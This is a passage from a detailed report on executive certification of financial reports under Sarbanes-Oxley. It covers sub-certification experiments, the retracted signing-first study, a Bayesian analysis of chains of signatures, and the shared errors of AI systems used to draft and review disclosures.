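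The law may also give companies less incentive to disclose weaknesses than lawmakers intended. According to the American Accounting Association, companies that had disclosed a weakness before restating their financial reports were more likely to face lawsuits and SEC action afterwards.

### Certification compared with independent testing

Officers began certifying under Section 302 in August 2002. The yearly assessment and the auditor's test of controls under Section 404 started more than two years later, and only at larger companies. Researchers can therefore directly compare what officers reported when they alone vouched for the controls with what was disclosed once auditors tested them.

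Hermanson and Ye (2009), in *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses*, studied 451 companies whose first Section 404 audit found their controls ineffective. Only 27%, or about 120 companies, had warned of any of the problems in the filings their officers certified earlier in the same financial year. A company counted as having warned investors even if it mentioned only one weakness out of five. At the other 330 or so, the officers had certified quarter after quarter without telling investors about weaknesses that the year-end work then revealed.

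Some of the failures to warn investors early have innocent explanations. A weakness can arise late in the year, and management found some of the weaknesses itself while preparing for the audit. An officer might also have told the auditors and the audit committee about a problem, as paragraph 5 requires, before investors heard of it. But the pattern resembles the one among restating companies. Early warning was more common where the weaknesses were severe, the auditors had put in more effort, the finance chief had changed and the audit committee met more often. It was less common at companies about to issue shares, which have an obvious reason not to announce that their accounts may be unreliable, and at those where the chief executive also chaired the board.

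A few months of Section 404 testing at the larger companies also turned up more material weaknesses than over two years of certification had. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found 261 companies that had disclosed a material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004, when certification was the main source of such disclosures. An analysis described in Compliance Week covered nearly 3,000 filings from the first season of Section 404 reports and found 360 adverse opinions, about one in eight. The two totals are only roughly comparable because the searches differed and companies may have saved up bad news for the first audit.

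Belina (2018), in *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures*, notes that quarterly reports should give early warning of weaknesses that the annual report will reveal, but that auditors don't attest to the controls behind the quarterly reports.

Independent testing also has large gaps. Every company in Rice and Weber's result had a Section 404 report, and in most of the reports that were wrong, the auditors had agreed with management. Even in the first season, at least 56 companies had to amend their reports because management and auditors had both missed a material weakness. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares these companies with 344 that reported their weaknesses at once. It found that such misses were more common at large companies and at clients of the four biggest audit firms, and less common where the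 audit committee met often.

Auditors also seem to have found many weaknesses by first finding errors in the accounts. Of the 360 adverse opinions, 192 accompanied large adjustments to the accounts at the year-end or on the auditor's initiative, and 152 accompanied restatements. About 80% of the companies had at least one of these. An adjustment made before publication protects investors because the wrong figure never reaches them, but by the time a restatement reveals a weakness, investors have already been given the wrong figure.

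Fraud is a harder test because the people responsible are trying to defeat the controls. Donelson, Ege and McInnis examined 127 frauds and found that an auditor had reported a material weakness before 36 of them (28%), according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication for accountants. That is roughly twice the share of adverse opinions in the first season, so the reports gave some warning, but investors in the other 91 companies got none. Ege said most such reports reflect accounting errors and infrequently precede a fraud.

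The most direct figures on accuracy come from 2006, when all public companies had been certifying for several years but only the larger ones had implemented Section 404. That year, restatements fell by 14% at companies under Section 404 and rose by 40% at companies not yet under it, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Both groups certified, so the difference cannot come from the signature alone. It might come from testing controls under Section 404, or from timing, because the larger companies had probably corrected a backlog of old errors when their controls were first tested, and the smaller ones had yet to do so. The groups also differ in size, and the figures cover only one year.

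The SEC's staff later reviewed the research and recommended keeping the auditor's attestation for companies already required to have it. The SEC's May 2026 proposal contradicts that recommendation. The evidence on early warnings is an argument against relying on officers and management alone, though much of it comes from the system's first years, when companies were still learning to assess their controls.

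### Earnings management before and after

Accounts can mislead without containing an error that would lead to a restatement. Earnings management means steering reported profit towards a target through choices that the rules allow or barely allow. For example, a company might lower its estimate of customer defaults or book a cost one quarter later. Much of this happens in accruals, the entries that record income or costs before cash moves. If a company's accruals repeatedly don't turn into cash, its reported profits were probably too high.

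Internal controls seem to matter to the reliability of financial reports. Janssen describes a 2007 study by Doyle, Ge and McVay, who found that accruals corresponded less closely to cash flow at companies with material weaknesses in their controls, mainly where the weakness affected the whole company. A critic has suggested that the small companies in the sample may explain the result. The finding also concerns the quality of controls, which an executive's signature may or may not improve.

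In India, the Companies Act of 2013 made certification mandatory for annual statements but not for quarterly results, so certified and uncertified figures can be compared. When many managers nudge profits up, for example from 1.98 million to 2.01 million, the second digit is a zero too often and a nine too rarely. Annual profits showed this pattern clearly before the Act, but afterwards the deviation was no longer statistically significant. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. This is consistent with certification discouraging rounding up, but the Act also changed the rules for auditors, who examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, so auditing could also explain the result. Even when second digits follow the expected pattern, the profits may be wrong in other ways.

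A company can also reach its earnings target by changing the business instead of the accounts. It can cut research or advertising in the last weeks of the quarter, and an officer can honestly certify the report because it states the lower costs accurately. If certification made accounting tricks riskier, some managers may have switched to this method, so a fall in suspicious accruals would overstate the gain to investors.

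### Why nobody has isolated the signature

To measure the effect of signing, a researcher would want several years of reports from two similar groups of companies, one whose officers certify and one whose officers do not. The 2002 order created such groups by accident, but the SEC extended certification to all public companies on August 29, about two weeks after the main deadline. That was enough time to study share prices, but far too little to study the accuracy of quarterly and annual reports.

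After that, a researcher can compare only the years before 2002 with the years after, and too much else changed in between. In the same Act, Congress created a new board to oversee auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, raised criminal penalties and gave the SEC more power. The collapse of Enron, WorldCom and Arthur Andersen also gave officers good reason to be more careful, even if they signed nothing. Scholz's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* includes certification as one of many events in a timeline of what affected restatements. The SEC shortened filing deadlines, introduced a special notice for accounts that investors should no longer rely on, and wrote a letter about lease accounting that itself led to restatements.

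The lease letter also shows why the restatement count is a poor measure. Companies restated because the SEC had clarified how to treat leases, so the count rose even though nobody had become less careful. The first control audits could also raise it by exposing errors from earlier years. A company that corrects three old mistakes looks worse in the count than one that never finds them. So neither a rise nor a fall in restatements after 2002 would prove whether certification worked.

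If the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal, researchers will have a better experiment than most of these. Companies just above and just below the new $2 billion threshold will be fairly similar, so comparing their restatements in a few years should show how much the auditor's attestation adds. The comparison will not measure the effect of the signature, because officers in both groups will still sign.

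## Does signing make people more honest or more willing to report problems?

Unlike company records, an experiment can isolate the effect of a signature. The experimenter randomly assigns some participants to sign and others not to. If the two groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the signature is the likely cause. But most participants are students or paid volunteers, making decisions about small sums or invented companies.

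### When the boss has already signed

The experiment closest to company practice measures how a signature affects the people who work under the signer. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) gave participants a case in which a superior had misappropriated (broadly, stolen) company assets. Participants judged whether an employee who knew about it would report it.

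In some versions of the case, the superior had signed a sub-certification stating that there was no fraud, and in the others there was no sub-certification. The researchers also varied whether the fraud came to light before or after the company had filed its reports with the SEC. Each participant saw only one version.

Lowe and his co-authors expected the superior's signature to make the employee feel less personally responsible for reporting, and so less likely to do it. Both the sense of responsibility and the intention to report were lower when the superior had signed than when nobody had.

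They also tested whether the loss of responsibility explained the loss of intention. An analysis of this kind usually splits the total effect in two:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

The term a is how much the signature changes felt responsibility, and b is how much the intention to report changes with responsibility when the signature is held constant. In this experiment, responsibility explained only part of the effect, so something else also contributed. The researchers controlled the signature but could only measure responsibility, so the evidence that the signature lowered intentions is stronger than the evidence about why it did.

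The result is a little surprising, because an employee who knows that the boss has stolen and then denied it in writing has more to report than before. Suppose a division president at Halvery Pumps, the invented company, steals from the division and then signs the quarterly form. An accounts clerk who knows of the theft might reason that the president has now formally answered for the division, and that the matter is between the president and head office. The clerk might also be more afraid, because a report would now accuse the president of a false written statement as well as theft. This fear could explain some of the effect that responsibility did not, though that is a guess.

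Many employees are in the clerk's position, since most sub-certifiers are senior and the people who see a fraud up close often work for them. The experiment gives companies a reason to doubt that having a division's senior managers sign will lead people below them to report what they know. It did not test what happens when the witness has to sign too, so it leaves open whether a longer list of sub-certifiers would help. Lowe and colleagues conclude cautiously that audit committees and senior executives may want to weigh the costs of sub-certification against its benefits.

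Participants were no less inclined to report a problem after the company had filed its report with the SEC than before. The researchers had expected employees to keep quiet after the filing because they would think management was less willing to investigate, but participants did not see management as less responsive. One null result is weak evidence, but it is mildly good news for companies that learn of problems late.

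The experiment measured what people say an employee would do. Nobody in it could lose a job or had to face a boss afterward, so the stated willingness to report is probably too high in every group. The comparison between groups can still hold if participants overstate by about the same amount whether or not the superior has signed. It would not hold if fear of retaliation in real offices is so strong that felt responsibility hardly matters. People also seem to understand these decisions poorly. Dungan, Young and Waytz surveyed 150 people from many professions about whistleblowing, and Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that participants were consistently bad at predicting which factors would matter. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a superior's signature can weaken the sense that reporting is one's own job, but much weaker evidence of how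 many real reports a company loses as a result.

### A promise that others can see

Signing may still make the signer more honest. *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?* (Davidson and Stevens, 2013) tested this with 124 students playing for real money. In each of nine rounds, an investor received between $5 and $13 and could send any part of it to a manager. The computer tripled the amount sent, and the manager decided how much to give back. A purely selfish manager gives back nothing, and an investor who expects that sends nothing. Players were anonymous and changed partners after every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

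One group played without a code of ethics. In a second, the manager read a short code about good faith, fairness, honesty and integrity, and clicked to continue. In the third, the manager also chose whether to certify that he or she would follow the code, and the investor saw that choice before deciding how much to send.

| | No code | Code only | Code with certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the investment returned | 63.5% | 59.5% | 89.3% |
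| The same, rounds 1–4 | 64.5% | 74.7% | 100.3% |
| The same, rounds 6–9 | 60.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% |
| Decisions in which the manager returned nothing | 24.4% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Average share of the investor's money sent | 36.9% | 31.7% | 49.6% |

The code alone had no benefit and arguably did harm. Investors who had seen it seem to have expected better treatment than they got, and over the rounds they cut the share of their money they sent to managers from 38.7% to 24.6%. With certification, managers returned much more and investors sent more.

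Managers declined to certify only six times, and on five of those occasions they returned nothing. A refusal was therefore a good warning, but refusals were too rare for certification to work mainly by exposing dishonest managers. Davidson and Stevens think that promising invoked a norm of keeping promises, and that explanation fits. But managers returned nothing in 21 of the 167 decisions in this group (12.6%), so on about 16 occasions a manager certified the code and still returned nothing.

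In the table, a return of 100% only gives investors back the money they sent, although the manager holds three times that amount. Even the certifying group averaged less than 100%. Its returns also fell over time, but its investors did not send less, so they continued to trust the managers' promise even as managers kept it less well.

The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the main tests appear to count 461 decisions as separate observations when only 62 managers made them. Even so, a gap of 30 points would be hard to explain by chance. A bigger problem is that these managers were promising to behave well in the future and could refuse, while certifying officers have to sign and are describing a report that already exists.

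### Signing in private, and under audit

A signature can change behaviour even if nobody will look at it. CPA Practice Advisor's *How Self-Certification Fosters Employee Honesty* (2016) describes experiments by Nicole Ang and Mandy Cheng in which graduate business students played managers whose projects were failing. Ending the project would help the company but set back the manager's career. About half of the 103 participants had to initial a short form accepting responsibility for the decision, understanding that it would be filed unread. The project was ended by 53% of those who initialled the form, compared with about 29% of those who only ticked a box.

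Ang and Cheng then told participants that a year had passed and the projects were still failing. Of the 15 people who had initialled the form and kept their project going, 14 kept it going again, a significantly higher rate than among those who had signed nothing. The researchers suggest that people who have put their name to a bad decision defend it to avoid admitting they were wrong. Alternatively, people who continue a failing project despite having to sign for it may be more stubborn to begin with. Either would be a concern when the same employees sign every quarter, because someone who signed for a doubtful figure in March has a reason to sign for it again in June.

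In a further experiment with 49 new participants, there was a 5% chance that internal auditors would review the decision and report to the manager's superior, and the form then made no difference. Ang and Cheng conclude that appeals to conscience are fragile and that formal monitoring can overwhelm them. Forty-nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result matters here because sub-certification always takes place alongside audits and reviews. On this evidence, the 24-point gain from the private form is a poor predictor of the gain a company would see.

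### The retracted claim about signing first

The most famous finding about signing and honesty was false. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four co-authors reported that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign at the top, before entering anything, than if they sign at the bottom. They suggested that signing first makes people think about honesty while they can still act on it. Moving the signature was easy, and governments in several countries tried it.

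The paper rested on two small laboratory studies and one large field study. In the laboratory, participants did a paid task and reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. In the field study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom. Customers have a reason to understate their mileage, so the higher figure appeared to be more honest.

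*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants in total. All five original authors took part in the sixth, which repeated the first laboratory study with 1,235 people instead of 101. The original effect was one standard deviation, which is very large for a change in where people sign. The repeated study found an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

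Kristal and colleagues also posted the field data, in which the two groups of customers had odometer readings that differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, used the file to show that somebody had fabricated the data. The distances driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher, as a random number generator would produce and real drivers would not. No customer seemed to have rounded a reading in the second set of odometer readings. Half of the baseline readings for customers' first cars were in a different typeface and were near copies of the other half, with up to 1,000 miles added. The data do not show who fabricated them. The journal's retraction notice is dated September 13, 2021, according to *Living #100*, a Many Co-Authors web page on the paper that includes a message from co-author Nina Mazar.

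The failure concerns only the timing of the signature, because the new studies compared signing early with signing late. Kristal and colleagues expressly make no claim about signing versus not signing. They mention two experiments, one from the retracted paper, in which people who signed at the end were no more honest than people who signed nothing. That comparison is closer to certification, since an officer signs once the report is written. But an officer knows months ahead that the signature is coming, and participants in these experiments did not.

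### Oaths and their wording

An honesty oath is a promise to tell the truth, made before reporting anything. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #24*, Mazar lists recent experiments on such oaths. The oaths reduced cheating in four published papers and increased it in another, by Cagala and colleagues. Differences in wording might explain some of that disagreement.

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested different wordings of an honesty oath. A group of 44 researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths, and 21,506 people in Britain and the United States then played an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Each participant saw one oath or none, so there were nearly 1,000 people per group if the groups were equal.

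Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant benefit. At the usual 5% threshold, luck alone would produce about one such increase, so some oaths clearly work. According to the *Management summary* by Prague University of Economics and Business, neither experts nor laypeople could reliably pick the best oaths in advance, although the experts did somewhat better.

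This is the strongest evidence in the field that a written commitment can reduce lying, because the study is large and compares the oaths with no oath. It also suggests that companies shouldn't assume their own wording works. Zickfeld and colleagues' experts chose oaths to reduce lying, and about half of those oaths still had no measurable effect. Many companies took their wording from Section 302, which Congress wrote to assign legal responsibility.

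### Clicking instead of signing by hand

Many sub-certifiers now sign in software, which might weaken any effect a signature has. *What's in a name?* (Chou, 2015) reported seven studies in which common electronic signatures did not curb dishonesty. In one, described on a teaching page from the textbook publisher Macmillan, participants signed by hand or electronically and then rolled two 12-sided dice in private. They got one ticket in a raffle for $50 for each point they reported, so they could easily cheat without being caught.

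Chou's explanation is that a click or a typed name gives people little sense of being personally present in the document. She compared handwriting with a checkbox, a typed name and several kinds of PIN. Only PINs that had personal meaning for the signer came close to handwriting, according to the Batten School, her department at the University of Virginia.

Other results make this less convincing. Kristal and colleagues ran a very similar dice game with 444 people, some reporting on paper and some online. Honest reports would average 13. People who signed first reported an average of 14.76, and people who did not sign first reported 14.48. Cheating was fairly low in all the groups. In Davidson and Stevens's game, managers certified by typing a random four-digit number and clicking "Accept", which is close to the weakest kind of signature in Chou's account, yet their behaviour still improved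 a lot. Perhaps it mattered more that the investor was told. A company that wants its forms to have more effect would probably do better to tell signers who reads them than to return to handwritten signatures.

### Honesty and diligence

In every experiment on signers, the participants already knew the truth. The dice players had seen their dice, and the managers with failing projects had seen the results, so a signature could only affect whether they acted on what they knew. Financial reports can also be wrong because nobody noticed an error, and an oath cannot make signers disclose errors they have not found.

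The mock tax form in the 2012 study shows how easily diligence and honesty get mixed up. Participants who signed it declared that they had "carefully examined" the return, which is a claim of diligence, and that it was correct to the best of their knowledge, which is a claim of honesty. The opening paragraphs of the Section 302 certification follow much the same pattern. The researchers measured only whether people lied about their earnings and expenses, not how carefully they had examined the return.

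A simple calculation shows why this matters. The number of errors that a signer reports is

errors in the document × share noticed × share of those disclosed

If a long draft has 100 errors, and the signer notices 30% of them and discloses 90% of those, 27 are reported. An oath that raised disclosure by 8.5 percentage points, the best result in Zickfeld and colleagues' study of tax compliance in a game, would increase that to between 29 and 30. If the signer instead checked more carefully and noticed 60% of the errors, 54 would be reported with no improvement in honesty. Apart from the 8.5 points, the starting figures are invented, and complying with taxes in a game is not the same as disclosing errors at work, but an oath can't do much while most errors go unnoticed.

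Signing could make people check more carefully, because they expect to answer for the result. The best hint of this comes from a study of auditing by Carcello and Li, cited by Davidson and Stevens, which found that audit quality in the United Kingdom improved after the partner in charge had to sign the audit report. The partner may have worked harder, or may have resisted pressure from the client to overlook a known problem, which would be a change in honesty rather than in care. Audit partners also have the training and staff to find errors, so their response to signing may not carry over to a busy manager with a finished draft.

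Someone who approves AI-drafted work usually has no motive to hide its errors and often doesn't know they are there. Most of the experiments on lying therefore provide little evidence about whether that person's signature makes the document more accurate. They are more relevant to whether the signer did the checking, which he or she certainly knows. A person who never opened the sources cannot honestly sign "I have compared every figure in this draft with its source", and an oath might deter that lie. "I believe this draft is accurate" is much easier to sign honestly without having looked. The sentence about sales managers on Halvery's form works in the same way. None of these experiments tested a form like that.

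Lowe and colleagues found that a superior's signature lowered subordinates' sense of responsibility in the fraud case. If it does the same with AI drafts, a junior analyst who spots an invented figure in a draft that a senior manager has approved may assume that the figure is now the manager's concern. Pointing out a software error is much less risky than accusing the boss of theft, so fear should hold the analyst back less. But unlike the witness to a theft, the analyst can easily believe that the manager has already checked the figure.

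## How much assurance can a chain of signatures carry?

An analyst and a manager may both sign for a figure that neither has checked, because each assumes the other did. The certifying officer can't tell from the forms, which look the same either way. But an officer who guesses how often the signers would have reported a problem if there were one can work out roughly how much weight to give a clean sub-certification (one without exceptions).

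### What a clean form is worth

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds of an error after a clean form = odds before × P(clean if there is an error) / P(clean if there is no error)

Suppose, for illustration, that an officer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a division's figures contain a material error. The sub-certifier flags a real error 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 2% of the time. A clean form is then 80% likely if there is an error and 98% likely if there is none. Receiving one multiplies the odds of an error by about 0.82, which lowers the chance from 10% to about 8.3%. The officer has learned very little, because the sub-certifier would probably have signed a clean form even if there were an error.

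If ten people check the same figures independently and all return clean forms, the odds of an error are multiplied by 0.82 ten times, and the chance of an error falls to about 1.4%. But if all ten relied on the same draft and would miss the same error, the nine forms after the first add no evidence, and the chance stays at about 8.3%.

Most real chains probably fall between these two cases. Suppose half of the possible errors are in a shared draft where no signer can see them, so signers object no more often than they would to a correct report. If each signer flags 38% of the other errors, each still flags 20% of all errors on average. Ten clean forms now lower the chance of an error to 5.3%, and a hundred more would leave it at about 5.3%.

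| What the officer receives | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| No form | 10% |
| One clean form | 8.3% |
| Ten clean forms, independent checks | 1.4% |
| Ten clean forms, half of the errors hidden from everyone | 5.3% |
| Ten clean forms, everyone misses the same errors | 8.3% |
| One exception | 53% |

The last row shows why exceptions deserve so much attention. An exception is ten times as likely when there is an error as when there is none, so it changes the officer's estimate far more than a single clean form does. Better checking also helps more than extra signatures. One clean form from somebody who catches 60% of errors lowers the chance of an error to 4.3%, further than clean forms from four independent signers who each catch 20%.

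Nobody seems to have measured how often sub-certifiers flag real errors. Only about a third of the companies that later restated because of weak controls had reported a weakness beforehand, so 20% is not absurdly low, though reporting a weakness is a different task from flagging an error. The assumption of ten signers is probably less realistic, because most of Halvery's 30 sub-certifiers sign for different things. The head of tax, for example, certifies almost nothing about pump sales. For any one figure, the finance chief may have only two or three relevant signatures.

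### Signers who follow other signers

Those two or three signatures may not be independent. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to accept something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue, which is right with probability p (more than a half), and sees earlier people's decisions but not their clues.

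The first person follows the clue. The second does the same if the clue agrees with the first decision, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two both accept, the third should accept even with a bad clue, because the earlier decisions outweigh it. The third decision therefore reveals nothing about the third person's clue, which leaves the fourth person in the same position, and so on down the line. This is an informational cascade, and nobody in it has to be lazy or afraid. The chance that a long line of people ends up in the wrong cascade is

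(1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

If each person's clue is right 70% of the time, the line ends up wrong about 25% of the time. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so adding everyone else in the line lowers the error rate by only five percentage points. Eleven people who pooled their clues and followed the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time.

The model fits Halvery less well than some other chains, because Halvery sends out its forms on the same day and most sub-certifiers don't see each other's answers. The danger is greater where several people approve the same figures in turn, such as a division's controller, its president and then the corporate controller. Bikhchandani and colleagues also considered what happens if people can see one another's clues. In that case, a long enough run of contrary clues reverses the group's decision, even after a bad start. A form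 that records what the signer checked and found gives the next person something like a clue, in addition to the decision that a bare signature would show.

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it, which provides evidence from real work. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in children's wards. Nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent, according to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. In the rest, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

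*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews, describes nurses working under a rule that two registered nurses "sign for" each medicine. Short of time and colleagues, they developed a quick joint check that satisfied the rule. One nurse reasoned that a dose that had been right on Wednesday was still right today. A sub-certifier who signs the same form every quarter could easily reason the same way.

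Second checks are sometimes useful. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, although the researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (Patient Safety Learning, 2020) also found that errors in the children's wards were rarer and less serious where nurses double-checked without being required to. Nurses who ask for a second opinion may really want one, but they may also be more careful in general, in which case the second check explains less of the difference.

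### What a summary leaves out

Many officers and committees see only a summary of the forms, and whoever compiles it decides which exceptions to mention. Suppose this person leaves out half of them, true and false alike. The officer then sees flags for only 10% of errors, although the sub-certifier flagged 20%. A clean line in the summary lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 9.2%, and ten independent clean lines lower it to 4.1%, compared with 1.4% if the summary included every exception.

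This assumes that the compiler drops exceptions at random. A sensible compiler drops the small ones, which does less harm when the problems are unrelated. But if three Halvery divisions each report one unrecorded $50,000 promise to take back pumps, the compiler may leave all three out of the summary as immaterial. The officer then never learns that the problem recurs across divisions. The compiler can avoid this by grouping exceptions by type before deciding which to leave out.

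Summaries also leave out how people checked. "No exceptions from 30 sub-certifiers" can cover both a controller who spent a day on the phone and a vice president who clicked through the form in a minute. An officer who doesn't ask how each of them checked has to give both certifications the same weight.

### Pressure from above

A sub-certifier can know about an error and still sign. The best evidence on pressure concerns the finance chief, who certifies the report but works for the chief executive, the other certifying officer. *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2010) examined whether finance chiefs take part in manipulation for their own gain or because the chief executive pushes them. The study compared companies that the SEC had accused of manipulating their accounts with similar companies that it had not. The sample covered 676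 companies accused of manipulation between 1982 and 2005, according to the Foster School of Business's *Who Cooks the Books?*.

Finance chiefs at the companies that manipulated their accounts had no more to gain from a higher share price than those at the comparison companies, which suggests that they did not take part for the money. The chief executives of the manipulating companies, however, had both stronger share-price incentives and more power than those at the comparison companies. In the SEC's enforcement documents, chief executives were also more likely than finance chiefs to appear as the organisers, and the SEC more often asked them to give up gains.

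The manipulating companies had also changed finance chiefs more often in the three years before the manipulation. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that some lost their jobs for refusing to take part. If so, the new finance chief's signature provides less assurance than it appears to, because the company has replaced someone who would not sign with someone who will. But finance chiefs might also have left because the business was in trouble, which is also a motive for manipulation.

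The other evidence is also indirect. Enforcement documents show what the SEC could establish, and a finance chief who cooperates has good reason to blame the chief executive. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC doesn't catch every offender and that they assume finance chiefs knew of the manipulation. Most of the period they studied came before Sarbanes-Oxley, so the study can't show whether certification makes finance chiefs better able to resist pressure. Still, pressure explains both the pay comparison and the enforcement documents better than the finance chief's own greed does.

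Experiments suggest that the pressure need not be heavy. In a study by Bishop, DeZoort and Hermanson, finance chiefs of public companies read a case in which the chief executive wanted a figure changed to meet a profit target. An order and a request had the same effect on their decisions, according to Coles College of Business' *Three Coles DBA Students Examine Key Corporate Governance Issues*. In *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility*, Davis, DeZoort and Kopp (2006) tested 77 management accountants, who are closer to the typical sub-certifier. Almost half padded a budget against explicit company policy when told to, although most saw an ethical conflict.

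In the Bayesian calculation, pressure is worse than carelessness. A careless signer misses errors more or less at random, so another signer may catch them. But a chief executive who wants a false figure can pressure everyone who might object. If they then flag it no more often than they would a true one, the ratio is 1, and any number of their signatures gives no evidence that the figure is true. Shevlin, who co-wrote the study, suggests that boards could insulate the finance chief from the chief executive, and says that some companies have the finance chief report directly to the audit committee. Sub-certifiers would need a similar way to bypass their own superiors.

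### Errors corrected before anyone signs

The calculation so far covers only what a reader can infer from the form about a finished report. It leaves out the mistakes that people find and correct while preparing to sign, which never appear in a count of exceptions.

In Bayesian terms, these corrections lower the prior chance of an error instead of adding evidence afterwards. If preparing to sign leads people to correct half of the material errors, the chance falls from about 10% to about 5% before the officer reads any forms. It would take nearly four independent clean forms to lower it as much. So a chain of signatures may be worth having even if its forms provide little evidence, provided that people prepare before signing.

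Nobody has shown how often sub-certifiers correct a draft before signing. A company could find out by saving the draft as it stood when the forms went out and counting the corrections made before the sub-certifiers signed. If quarter after quarter passes with no exceptions and no corrections, either the drafts are excellent or nobody is reading them.

### One draft behind many signatures

AI drafting makes it easier for many signers to rely on the same source. Suppose Halvery gives its four divisions the same AI system to draft their notes on revenue, and the system wrongly treats every sale as final once the pumps ship. All four notes will contain the same mistake. This is a common-source error, a mistake that reaches several reviewers through the same draft, model or dataset, so their approvals are not independent. If the divisions' accountants had drafted the notes themselves and one had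 misread the rule, head office might have noticed that one note differed from the other three. Since all four notes now agree, head office may take that as confirmation that they are right.

Different AI systems often make the same mistakes, so giving each division a different one would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

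A newer test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, so the vote sometimes missed a right answer that a model had given.

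Multiple-choice questions limit how models can be wrong, so programs are a useful second test. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding systems from several developers write programs from one specification, then ran the 48 that passed an initial screen on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same test case in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs had made the same geometrical mistake. Human programmers working from this specification in 1986 also made overlapping errors, so the fair comparison is with people who share training and instructions.

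Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which any two better ones could outvote. Voting is much better at removing one signer's odd mistake than a mistake most signers share. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting across 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written every program in the group.

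Departments can also share a source by checking their work with the same AI system. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the original records of the same-model reviews. None of these studies tested company reports.

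A certifying officer often can't tell from the forms whether this problem exists. Only 3% of the companies in EY's survey ask sub-certifiers whether AI contributed to the disclosure or to the information they supplied.

Signatures can be independent even when the divisions share an AI system. If each division's controller compares the draft with the division's own contracts and ledger, the four checks rely on separate sources, even though the same system produced the drafts. The controllers would catch a wrong figure this way, but perhaps not a wrong reading of an accounting rule, unless they also looked up the rule. Some errors affect only one division's note, such as a mistake caused by uploading an outdated contract.

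The risk also doesn't rise much if the departments already shared a source. Many companies have one accounting manual, one ledger system and one template from last year, and a mistake in any of these reaches every department whether or not the company uses AI. A shared system can even be easier to correct, because once somebody finds the misreading at one division, head office knows to look for it at the other three.

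A shared drafting system might also make fewer errors. If it cut the chance of a material error from 10% to 2%, ten completely dependent clean forms would leave a chance of about 1.6%, close to the 1.4% for ten independent signers with the worse draft. Nearly all of the assurance would then come from the drafting system rather than the signers. The 2% is illustrative, like the other inputs, and a company would have to measure the rate on its own reports.

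## What happens to the executives when a certified report proves wrong?

Even a careful certifying officer with a good certification chain will sometimes sign a report that is wrong. What happens next depends largely on what the officer knew. A prosecutor who wants to send the officer to prison has to prove knowledge, but the officer's own company may have to take back part of a bonus even if the officer did nothing wrong. Between these extremes are several civil claims:

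| Route | Who brings it | What they must show about the officer | What the officer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution, Section 906 | Justice Department | Knew that the report did not comply | Liberty, fines |
| Action for false certification, Rule 13a-14 | SEC | Unsettled | Civil penalties, the right to run a public company |
| Fraud claim, Section 10(b) | Investors or the SEC | Scienter, meaning knowledge or recklessness | Damages or penalties |
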